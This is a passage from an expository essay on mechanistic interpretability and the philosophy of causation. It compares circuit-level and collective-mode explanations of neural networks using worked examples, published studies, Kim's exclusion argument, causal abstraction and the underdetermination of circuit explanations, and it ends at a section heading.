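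They also fitted latent circuits to Mante and colleagues' recordings from monkeys and found suppression there too. This is consistent with the earlier finding that irrelevant signals reach the recorded area, because the suppression could happen inside it. The model's patterns account for only 11% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7% in the other's. When the researchers refitted the model without connections between nodes, its patterns showed less suppression, so the conclusion depends partly on the model. In support of the conclusion, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed, as predicted, when the monkeys chose wrongly on trials where motion and colour pointed to different choices. Nobody has tested the conclusion by changing the monkeys' activity along the model's patterns.

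The method also can't find a role unless the researchers have provided a node for it. They assigned each of the eight nodes an input or output in advance. With those roles fixed, the fitted circuit is fairly stable. For any one network, the ten best of 100 fits had almost the same connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. The circuits varied more across 200 trained networks and fell into three clusters, though all three used inhibition to suppress irrelevant signals.

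### Counting characters along a curve

Much text is wrapped at a fixed width, so a language model continuing it has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must add up the tokens' lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

One description uses many sparse features, each responding to a certain range of character counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a certain place. The other description uses a single curve in a low-dimensional part of the activation space, where position along the curve represents the count. The two descriptions are related because the features divide this curve into segments.

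The attention heads provide the best reason to prefer the curve. They "twist" it, which helps the model estimate how far it is from the end of the line. A simplified version of such a twist uses a circle. Put a count of n characters at an angle of 3n degrees and a line width of w characters at 3w degrees. A head first turns the count by 15 degrees, the equivalent of five characters, and then measures how well the two directions match:

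match = cos(3° × (w − n − 5))

On a line 80 characters wide, the match is 1 at 75 characters, 0.71 at 60 and −0.26 at 40. On a line 60 characters wide, it is 1 at 55. This head therefore detects when five characters are left, whatever the line width. In the curve description, this rule is a single angle. If we instead describe the head with 20 features for the count and 20 for the width, the same rule is spread across 400 possible connections, and a reader would have to find the pattern in those 400 numbers.

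The two descriptions also suggest different experiments. We can use the features to choose what to suppress if we want to disrupt counts near 40 but not near 70. The curve suggests that a state between two features represents an intermediate count. It also suggests that adding a large vector is a poor way to raise the count, because moving in a straight line soon takes the state off the curve.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats part of the analysis in models with public weights. It finds features whose activity rises to a peak at a certain position in the line and then falls. Automatically generated labels often miss these features' role in counting, since each label describes a feature on its own and the role depends on the feature's neighbours along the curve.

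The count resembles a mode coordinate in that it follows a simple rule from token to token, increasing by the length of each new token. But a transformer does not store a count and update it as a recurrent network would. In a recurrent network with a line attractor, pushing the count at one token would shift the count at the next. Pushing it in a transformer's residual stream can't shift the next token's count at the same depth, because attention passes information only to later layers.

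### Circuits that compete during training

Language models can learn a pattern from their input without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a simple case by training two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K tables, which gave the probability that any symbol would follow any other.

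The transformers used four strategies at different times. The simplest predicts each symbol according to how often it has appeared so far. A better one counts pairs. If B has followed A three times and C has followed A once, it gives B a 75% chance after the next A. Both strategies also work on sequences from new tables. The other two use either single symbols or pairs to identify which of the K training tables produced the sequence, and then use that table's probabilities.

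To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the information on one connection at a time with its average and measured the change in the predictions. In the pair-counting circuit, the first attention layer gives each position information about the symbol before it, and the second finds the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In the circuit that identifies the table from pairs, the first layer also collects pairs, but the second averages evidence over the whole sequence into a vector that represents the table. The last MLP block combines this vector with the current symbol to retrieve the probabilities.

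The collective description consists of four numbers calculated from the attention patterns. They measure how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, how strongly the second attends to symbols that followed earlier matches, and how many positions each layer attends to. The second layer attends to a few positions when the transformer counts pairs, and to many when it identifies the table from pairs. Gibson and colleagues used these numbers to track which circuit was active during training, for many values of K.

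They also explain why one circuit replaces another. The pair-counting circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of tables. If there are few tables, the network learns to identify them before the pair-counting circuit can form. Above a first threshold, the pair-counting circuit wins the race, but the network may still switch to identifying tables later. The time until this switch follows

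waiting time ∝ 1 / (K₂ − K)²

where K₂ is a second threshold. Halving the distance to K₂ makes the wait four times as long. Gibson and colleagues propose that above K₂ the network never switches, because it can't reliably store and retrieve that many tables. They inferred this threshold from the growing waiting times, and they present it as a hypothesis.

We need the circuit diagram to see how a circuit works and what should fail when we cut a connection, and the race to explain which circuit appears, when, and why training on more tables produces a different one. The four attention numbers connect the two accounts because they identify the circuit at every stage. They are summaries of the network's behaviour rather than modes, since none has been shown to follow a rule of its own. The closest Gibson and colleagues come to such a rule is a set of equations for how the pair-counting circuit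 forms in a simplified transformer. The equations predict how the circuit's formation time depends on sequence length, and experiments with a standard transformer matched the prediction.

### From local paths to shared patterns

Researchers found the translation separately in each of these cases. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) propose a general translation for recurrent networks. They argue that we can recover a network's function by adding up all the paths through its connections, but not by looking at the connections individually.

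For a linear network, algebra already guarantees a version of this. In the two-neuron network, adding up paths of every length gives

I + W + W² + W³ + … = [[5.71, 4.29], [4.29, 5.71]]

where I stands for paths of length zero. Each neuron's direct connection to the other is half as strong as its connection to itself, 0.3 against 0.6. Over all paths, its effect on the other is three-quarters as strong as its effect on itself. The modes show why. Adding up the paths multiplies the sum of the two activations by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but multiplies their difference by only 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. The slowest mode dominates the total, so local connections produce a widely shared pattern.

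Experiments are needed to test whether this still works in trained nonlinear networks. Sharma and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs to average, subtract, add or multiply noisy signals over five steps. They added up the paths from every input to every output, giving longer paths less weight, then compared the totals with the ideal effect of each input on each output.

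| Correlation with the ideal map | Sum over paths | Weights between hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The path sums match the ideal map well, but the comparison with the weights is unfair. The ideal map connects inputs to outputs, while the weights in the last column connect hidden units to each other. Renumbering the hidden units would change the weights' correlation with the ideal map without changing what the network does. A better baseline would be the shortest paths, which run from an input through one hidden unit to an output.

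A second experiment suggests that this baseline would do well. Sharma and colleagues gave the network useful signals and pure noise at alternate steps. Earlier inputs take longer paths, so each path length corresponds to one arrival time. The expected pattern appeared at the path lengths for useful signals and mostly disappeared at those for noise, which supports their claim that path length reveals timing. But the pattern was already visible in the shortest paths, so recovering the layout of the task may not require a sum over many lengths.

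They also penalised strong paths during training instead of strong individual weights. On both tasks they tried, the best network trained this way had a lower error than the best one trained with the usual penalty, and its performance held up better when they increased the penalty. The path penalty is therefore useful for training, but this is only indirect evidence for an explanation of how networks compute.

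None of these experiments compares path sums with the recorded activity of the hidden units, where a collective mode would appear. The strongest results are for averaging, subtraction and addition, where the ideal map is linear. Fixed path strengths may be a poor guide to larger non-linear networks. In a transformer, attention changes path strengths with every input, so researchers would have to calculate a new sum for each prompt.

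## Can causal explanations at two levels both be true?

The eight nodes in Langdon and Engel's circuit and the 50 units of the network it summarises both seem to cause the network's behaviour, since changing the circuit had similar effects to changing the network. But the 50 units already determine everything the network does, so it isn't obvious what is left for the eight nodes to cause.

### The exclusion argument

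The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this problem about minds and brains. Many philosophers hold that an intention to reach for a piece of fruit isn't the same thing as any one pattern of firing neurons, because different patterns could underlie the same intention. They also hold that the intention can't change unless something physical changes, a relation they call supervenience. Kim argued that an intention of this kind can't cause anything:

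1. The arm's movement has a physical cause that is sufficient for it, namely a pattern of firing neurons.
2. The intention supervenes on that pattern but is distinct from it.
3. If one property is sufficient to cause an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. (This is the exclusion principle.)
4. So the intention doesn't cause the movement.

We can make the same argument about the two-neuron network. Its activations x₁ and x₂ determine everything that happens next. Their sum supervenes on them, and it is distinct from them because many pairs of activations have the same sum. The exclusion principle then implies that the sum causes nothing.

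Successful interventions don't refute this argument. Researchers can change a mode only by changing units, so a supporter of Kim can attribute every effect to the units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* calls a property in this position a freeloader. Behaviour may depend on the property, but only because the property depends on something else that causes the behaviour.

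The same argument applies to circuits, so it gives no reason to prefer them to modes. A neuron's activation in a language model is a number that a chip stores electrically, and differently built chips can store the same number. If neurons leave no causal role for modes, then by the same reasoning the electronics leave none for neurons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem extends to every property that different physical systems can realise, including those of biology and geology. Some philosophers take this as evidence that the argument is flawed. Others reply that we still have to explain how such properties can be causes.

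### Causes that fit their effects

Stephen Yablo's reply begins with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks when shown a crimson square. The square's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but it seems wrong to call that the cause, since the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too. Yablo proposes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with just enough detail to bring the effect about.

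List and Menzies (2009) turn this idea into two conditions in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and absent whenever F is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients if and only if the dose is at least 150 mg, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg wouldn't have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked. "At least 150 mg" meets both.

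Suppose the two-neuron network answers "yes" if the sum of its activations will be at least 0.9 one step from now. Each step multiplies the sum by 0.9, so the network answers "yes" exactly when the present sum is at least 1. If the state is (0.7, 0.4), the fact that the sum is at least 1 meets both conditions. The fact that the state is (0.7, 0.4) fails the second, because (0.8, 0.3) would also have produced a "yes".

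List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It occurs when the effect would still occur despite small changes in how the higher-level property is realised. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, the lower-level cause would exclude the higher-level one. In some systems both properties make a difference. Kim treated the exclusion principle as a truth about the concept of causation, but on this account we have to examine each system to see whether the principle holds.

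The result rules out only the exact state (0.7, 0.4) as the cause, not the individual neurons. Lowering neuron 1 from 0.7 to 0.5 would change the answer to "no", so its activation makes a difference too. List and Menzies restrict their argument to properties that are either present or absent, and note that variables with many values need a more general treatment. For graded quantities like activations, the neurons and their sum can both make a difference.

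In James Woodward's interventionist theory, one variable causes another, roughly, if some intervention on the first would change the second, so an average can be a cause. Woodward discusses an experiment in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech used average firing rates in a monkey's brain to predict which of eight targets it would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate. If changing the sequence while keeping the rate would leave the reach unchanged, then the rate, or the intention it encodes, explains the reach better than the exact sequence does.

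### Replies on Kim's behalf

Kim had in mind causation as production, in which the cause brings the effect about, so he would not accept that difference-making is the kind of causation at issue. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, draws a related distinction. Production causes are physical events that drive other events, while dependence causes are standing conditions, such as connection strengths, that explain why a burst of activity has the effect it does. Mitchell thinks neuroscientists need both.

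List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill has produced his not getting pregnant. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, goes further and argues that the exclusion argument doesn't fit well with any systematic theory of causation. Production is also an awkward basis for claiming that neurons, rather than modes, are the causes in an artificial network, because if anything produces the next activation in that sense, it is the electronics.

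A second reply is to accept interventionism and try to rebuild the exclusion argument within it. A good experiment changes one possible cause while holding the others fixed, but we can't change the sum of two activations while holding both fixed. If testing a mode requires holding the individual activations fixed, no mode could qualify as a cause. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a robust debate over whether interventionists may reject the exclusion principle. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the argument, then propose a way to avoid its conclusion.

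*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) suggests why the demand to hold everything else fixed is unreasonable here. Suppose a patient will have heatstroke if their temperature reaches 40 °C (104 °F). We can't set the Fahrenheit temperature to 104 while holding the Celsius temperature at 37, because the two are related by definition. The paper first disconnects the Celsius variable from its usual causes. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 then makes the Celsius variable 40, and the model correctly predicts heatstroke. Likewise, we can't change the sum of two neurons' activations without changing at least one of them.

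We can also hold the sum fixed and vary the neurons. If activation moves from neuron 1 to neuron 2 while the sum stays at 1, the next sum is still 0.9. So once the present sum is fixed, the individual neurons make no further difference to later sums. The philosophers Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer made this kind of argument about minds in defending Donald Davidson's theory. Louise Antony replied that the argument fails on that theory. According to the theory, no strict laws govern mental properties, so we can't say what a decision would have caused if its physical properties had been different. Her reply doesn't apply to the network, because the sum obeys an exact law.

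A third difficulty is deciding which alternatives count as "similar". Crimson would make a difference to the peck if the only alternative were blue, but not if the alternative were another red. List and Menzies accept that the relevant alternatives depend on the context. A claim about a mode is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which changes to the network it covers.

### Intervene, then summarise

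Causal abstraction builds that specification into the definition. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start with a detailed causal model, a coarser one and a list of interventions allowed on the detailed model. A function τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and a function ω turns each detailed intervention i into a coarse one. The two models are consistent if, for every intervention on the list,

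τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

Making a detailed intervention and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then making the corresponding coarse intervention. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention. And if we can add one detailed intervention to another without undoing the first, the same must hold for their coarse versions.

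In the two-neuron network, τ adds the two activations, and the coarse model multiplies the sum by 0.9. The table shows three ways to raise the sum by 0.2 from (1, 0), and compares the results under the network's usual connections, [[0.6, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6]], and a second set, [[0.7, 0.3], [0.1, 0.6]].

| Change | New state | Next sum, usual connections | Next sum, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 to neuron 1 | (1.2, 0) | 1.08 | 0.96 |
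| Add 0.1 to each neuron | (1.1, 0.1) | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Add 0.2 to neuron 2 | (1, 0.2) | 1.08 | 0.98 |

With the usual connections, the coarse model predicts 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and all three changes give that result, so the sum passes the test. With the second set of connections, the next sum is 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂, which depends on how the extra activation is divided between x₁ and x₂. Raising the sum by 0.2 therefore has no single effect, and no rule based on the sum alone can be right.

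A different weighted sum passes instead. We look for a number c such that the next value of x₁ + cx₂ is a fixed multiple of the present value. The next value is

(0.7 + 0.1c) x₁ + (0.3 + 0.6c) x₂

so we need 0.3 + 0.6c to be c times 0.7 + 0.1c. This simplifies to c² + c − 3 = 0, and one solution is c = 1.30. Each step then multiplies x₁ + 1.30x₂ by 0.83, however we change the neurons. The other solution gives x₁ − 2.30x₂, with a factor of 0.47.

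The same reasoning works for any linear network. Let the row of weights u define the coordinate u·x. One step later its value is (uW)·x. If uW isn't a multiple of u, we can find two states that have the same coordinate now but different ones at the next step. So a weighted sum has dynamics of its own only if

uW = λu

which makes u a left eigenvector of W. (The eigenvectors defined earlier, with Wv = λv, are right eigenvectors.) Rubenstein and colleagues prove a related result for averages, which pass if every column of the connection matrix adds up to the same number. In the usual two-neuron network, both columns add up to 0.9. In the second network they add up to 0.8 and 0.9.

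Several coordinates can also pass the test together when none passes alone. The overlaps in Hopfield's network do, because the current overlaps with all the stored patterns determine the next overlaps. Langdon and Engel's eight nodes nearly pass, since the predicted effects of an intervention differ slightly from the actual effects.

### What the test leaves open

A coarse model that works for one set of interventions can fail when we add others. The rule for the sum covers pushes to the state, but not cutting a connection or clamping a neuron (holding it at a fixed value). For example, if we clamp neuron 2 at zero, the factor of 0.9 no longer applies.

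Another summary of the same network does cover clamping. Give neuron 1 a constant input of 1 at every step. The network settles at (5.71, 4.29), and these settled values obey

x₁ = 0.75 x₂ + 2.5

x₂ = 0.75 x₁

If we hold neuron 2 at zero, the first equation predicts that neuron 1 will settle at 2.5, as it does in the full network. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such equilibrium models pass the test for linear systems in which every step brings different states closer together. Unlike the modes, these models don't describe how quickly the network settles. The sum and the equilibrium model are both correct about the interventions they cover, so the choice between them depends on the experiment.

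The answer also depends on which output we want to explain. Suppose the usual network's output is x₁ alone. Half the sum then predicts the output imperfectly, because x₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. The table shows two runs that start with the same sum.

| Step | x₁, starting from (1, 0) | x₁, starting from (0, 1) | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
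| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.351 | 0.365 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.295 |

At step 1, the first run's output is twice the second's, and the sum can't explain why. By step 5, the difference has died away and the sum explains nearly everything. A slow mode can therefore causally explain a late output well but an early output poorly.

### When an intervention is ambiguous

The best-known failure of this kind involves total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the example to show how causal models go wrong, and Rubenstein and colleagues retell it. Researchers tested the claim by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and the trials disagreed about whether more of it was harmful. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which current medical opinion holds to be harmful, and HDL, which it holds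 to be protective. Two diets could therefore raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL.

Suppose each extra unit of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and each extra unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising the total by 10 could add 20 to the score, subtract 10 from it, or do anything in between. In our second network the same ambiguity was only between 0.96 and 0.98, but here even the direction of the effect is undetermined. The combination 2 × LDL − HDL would pass the test, because every diet that raises it by 10 has the same effect on the score.

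*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that total cholesterol and heart disease may have no adequate causal diagram of their own, even though they are correlated. Because of the correlation, a diagram containing only these two variables needs an arrow, but neither an arrow from cholesterol to heart disease nor the reverse gives the right predictions for the interventions that the paper considers. Similarly, a direction in a language model's activity might correlate strongly with an answer, yet two pushes of the same size along it could have opposite effects because they change the rest of the activity differently.

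Researchers can check for this without finding the left eigenvectors. They can raise a proposed mode coordinate by the same amount in several ways, for example by changing different groups of neurons. If the coordinate's later value and the output depend on which neurons they changed, the coordinate isn't a cause at its own level, even if it predicts undisturbed runs well.

### Groups, rotations and partial matches

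Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019. In their constructive abstraction, each coarse variable has its own set of detailed variables, and the sets don't overlap. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. The network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the one within the second.

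In a hand-built network, two hidden neurons compare the first pair of objects. One outputs x₁ − x₂ and the other outputs x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. Both outputs are zero when the objects match, and one is positive when they don't, so together the two neurons correspond to one coarse variable, "the first pair is the same". Another two neurons do the same for the second pair.

In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues couldn't match groups of neurons in a trained network to the steps of this algorithm. They found a match when they first rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, so that the variables were directions instead of neurons. The two-neuron network also needs a rotation, because its sum and difference each depend on both neurons and so can't be assigned to separate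 groups. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns them into two separate variables (up to a constant factor), and we can then drop the difference.

Collective modes fit within causal abstraction as long as we allow rotations. Researchers have to limit which changes of variables count, though, because the test becomes trivial if any mapping is allowed.

Most real networks will pass only approximately. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. They compared its layers with simple causal models, such as one that first computes X + Y and then adds Z. For each causal model, they looked for directions in the residual stream that could carry the intermediate value. They swapped the activity along those directions between two runs and counted how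 often the network's new answer matched the causal model's.

Up to layer 4, the network carried the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, none of the models that add two numbers first was fully accurate, though the one that starts with X + Y did better than the others. One model was fully accurate at every layer, but it explains very little because it adds all three numbers in a single step.

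Pîslar and colleagues solve this by using different models for different inputs, and a model with no internal steps for inputs that fit none of the others. This creates a trade-off between how many inputs the explanation covers and how accurate it is. A claim that a network "computes X + Y first" can therefore be true of some inputs and false of others at the same layer. A claim about a mode could also be true of only some inputs, if the mode follows its rule in only one region of activation space.

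### Must a dynamical model map onto parts?

Some philosophers think correct predictions about interventions aren't enough for an explanation. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a dynamical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it maps onto the mechanism behind it. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to its causal relations.

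One of their targets was a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. If people wag both index fingers left and right in parallel and gradually speed up, at some point they switch involuntarily to a mirror-image movement, in which the fingers move towards each other and apart. The model has one variable, φ, which measures how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's:

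rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Mirror-image movement corresponds to φ = 0 and parallel movement to φ = 180 degrees. Near 180 degrees, a small deviation changes at a rate of a − 4b times its size. It shrinks if b is more than a quarter of a, and grows otherwise. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, so parallel movement eventually becomes unstable. The model predicts this switch well, but φ isn't a part of the brain or the hand. In Kaplan and Craver's view, the equation describes the switch but doesn't yet explain it.

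Critics reply that leaving out details can be a virtue. The philosopher Lauren Ross argued in 2015 that some dynamical models explain why neurons with quite different molecular machinery respond to stimulation in the same way. A description of one neuron's molecules couldn't explain this, because neurons with different molecules respond the same way. Likewise, listing all the parts of one network wouldn't explain why networks with different architectures store three bits using similar fixed points.

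The disagreement arises partly because people ask different questions. A general model may best explain what many systems have in common, while Kaplan and Craver's requirement fits questions about how one particular system works. As an example of such a question, the philosopher Aliya Rumana asks in The Transmitter how people stop a movement they have already begun. Brain scans pointed to a region near the front of the brain. That region has a short route to the basal ganglia, which suggested that a signal to stop could overtake the signal to move. She concludes that researchers should first find the parts involved and then ask how their structure produces their effects.

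Modes of an artificial network can meet the mapping requirement more easily than φ could. The coordinate is a known weighted sum of neurons, and we can often derive its rule from the connections. In the two-neuron network, for example, the factor of 0.9 is 0.6 + 0.3. Modes found only from recordings are closer to the finger model, because their rule is fitted to past activity. An intervention test would help them partly meet the requirement, but deriving the rule from the weights would show how the network produces it.

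Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a similar standard for language models. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so matching the final output isn't enough. They also point out that researchers already know every low-level fact about a neural network and still don't understand it. This is a practical reason to use higher-level variables, whether or not one accepts Kim's argument.

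### Can a coarse description be more causal?

Causal abstraction allows two levels to agree. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2013, that the coarse level can have more causal power than the detailed one. They call this causal emergence and measure it with effective information. To calculate it, set the system to each of its states equally often and record what happens next. Then

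effective information = uncertainty about the next state overall − average uncertainty once we know which state we set

A system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with equal probability. From D, it stays in D. If we set the system to each state equally often, all four states are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. If we know the starting state, 1.58 bits remain when it is A, B or C, and none remain when it is D. The remaining uncertainty averages 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

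If we treat A, B and C as a single state, the system has two states and always stays in the same state, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure the coarse description is more causal, because grouping the states has removed the randomness.

The main objection is that the comparison uses different interventions at the two levels. Setting the two coarse states equally often means setting D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. If we use these proportions in the detailed description as well, its effective information is also 1 bit. In general, when both descriptions use the same interventions, a summary can't contain more information about what follows than the full state does. The apparent gain therefore comes from choosing to set all states equally often at each level, and that choice needs a justification.

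Effective information can also favour a grouping that fails the commuting test. Suppose C has a 10% chance of moving to D, with the other 90% split evenly between A, B and C. Setting the system to the group {A, B, C} is now ambiguous, because the chance of an immediate move to D is zero from A and 10% from C. Yet if we set the three states in the group equally often, the coarse description scores 0.89 bits and the detailed one scores 0.73 bits.

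The measure can also miss good summaries. In a deterministic system with finitely many states, the detailed description always scores highest if no two states have the same successor. The two-neuron network is also deterministic, and no two of its states have the same successor. Its sum is a good causal variable, but there is no randomness or merging of states for the grouping to remove. Hoel's measure may help to choose among coarse descriptions of a noisy system, but it doesn't show that a mode has causal power beyond that of the neurons.

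### Coarse-graining by scale

Physicists move between levels using a well-developed method called renormalisation. They average over the finest details of a system, rescale what remains, and repeat. At each stage they track the numbers that set how strongly the parts interact. They call combinations of these numbers relevant if they grow under repeated averaging and irrelevant if they shrink. A few stay about the same. Materials with different atoms can behave alike at large scales because they differ only in irrelevant combinations.

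In 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues proposed something similar for neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They distinguish the coarse-graining that a network learns from the coarse-graining that researchers impose with their tools. A language model, for example, may track a text's topic over long stretches while handling the grammar of each phrase. A researcher's sparse autoencoder, by contrast, might have one feature for scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein and Turing when the autoencoder gets more units. A good tool's level of detail should match the distinctions that the network has learned.

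The proposal is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks satisfy the strict conditions of renormalisation in physics. The largest gap is that networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. A physicist can average over nearby atoms, but "nearby" in a language model could refer to neighbouring words, similar texts or similar activation states, and each choice may give a different coarse description. Greenspan and colleagues think any natural scale will probably combine several of these, and that researchers will have to discover it.

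A "relevant" combination is also different from a "slow" or "growing" mode. A relevant combination grows as the description gets coarser, whereas a growing mode grows as the network runs, so a pattern could be one without being the other.

The most useful part of Greenspan and colleagues' agenda is its demand for guaranteed bounds on how much the discarded details could still affect the behaviour of interest. In the two-neuron network, for example, if the output is x₁ and we keep only the sum, the error after t steps is half the initial difference times 0.3ᵗ. For any starting state with a difference of at most 1, the error after five steps is therefore at most about 0.0012. For large language models, researchers have measured average errors on the texts they tested. A guarantee would also have to cover unusual inputs on which a discarded pattern matters.

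## Can conflicting explanations fit the same network?

The connections and the two modes both describe the two-neuron network correctly, because we can calculate the modes from the connections. A different problem arises when two researchers propose different circuits for the same behaviour and both circuits pass every test. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories. Showing that circuits and modes are compatible doesn't solve this problem, because there may be several rival circuits and several rival sets of modes.

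### Two circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. (This function is called XOR.) It has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b)

h₄ = max(0, b − a)

Its score is h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, and it answers "yes" if the score is at least 1.

| a, b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Score | Answer |
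|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Anna keeps only h₁ and h₂, finds that the network still gets every answer right, and concludes that it checks for "at least one, but not both". Ben keeps only h₃ and h₄, finds the same accuracy, and concludes that the network checks for "a without b, or b without a". They disagree if each claims to have found how the network computes its answer, but not if each claims only that their circuit is sufficient.

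Patching settles this case. We run the network on (0, 1) but copy h₁ and h₂ from a run on (0, 0). Anna's account predicts "no", but the score is still 1, so the network answers "yes". The same experiment on h₃ and h₄ refutes Ben's account. The network runs both computations in parallel.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many conflicting explanations of the same network pass the standard tests. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, starting with one that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

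They first looked for every subnetwork that gave the right answers by itself, and found 85 of these circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the gates' values matched the neurons' activity at every step. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The numbers are this large partly because researchers can choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In our example, h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes h₁ mean "at least one", and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it mean "both". The second reading fails in Anna's circuit because (0, 0) and (0, 1) would then give the same values of h₁ and h₂, but they need different answers. Readings that fail in this circuit may still work in others.

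Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and then searching the network for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping those values between runs and scoring how well the algorithm predicted the result. Both algorithms had matches that scored 100%, 159 in all.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the largest circuits.

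Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that differ only in placement can both be right, for example when a network passes a value from one layer to the next and two researchers find it in different layers. The conflict between the two algorithms for XOR is harder to dismiss, because both passed the swapping test that Anna's and Ben's accounts fail.

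The problem may also be less severe in networks that compute several functions at once. When the same hidden neurons had to do this, the number of explanations fell, though only up to about four functions. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They don't claim to have shown the same problem in language models, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should explain why.

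### Do we need a single explanation?

Méloux and colleagues leave this question open. Several explanations may serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues see an example of this in the dispute over interpretability illusions. Makelov's group asked whether a network normally uses a direction, and Wu's group replied partly that the direction still predicts and controls the output.

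This pragmatic answer works only when the rival explanations predict the same results for the experiments we care about. Anna and Ben agree about all four ordinary inputs, but Anna predicts that setting h₁ to zero will make the network always answer "no", when in fact all four answers stay the same. Someone who wanted to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling a circuit would need to know about the second pathway.

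Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough to settle on a single explanation. One extra node seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm, and in their experiments size didn't single out one explanation. They suggest that researchers should also have to account for the parts of the network they leave out. In our example, Anna would have to explain what h₃ and h₄ do, and she would discover Ben's circuit.

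### When the translation does the computing

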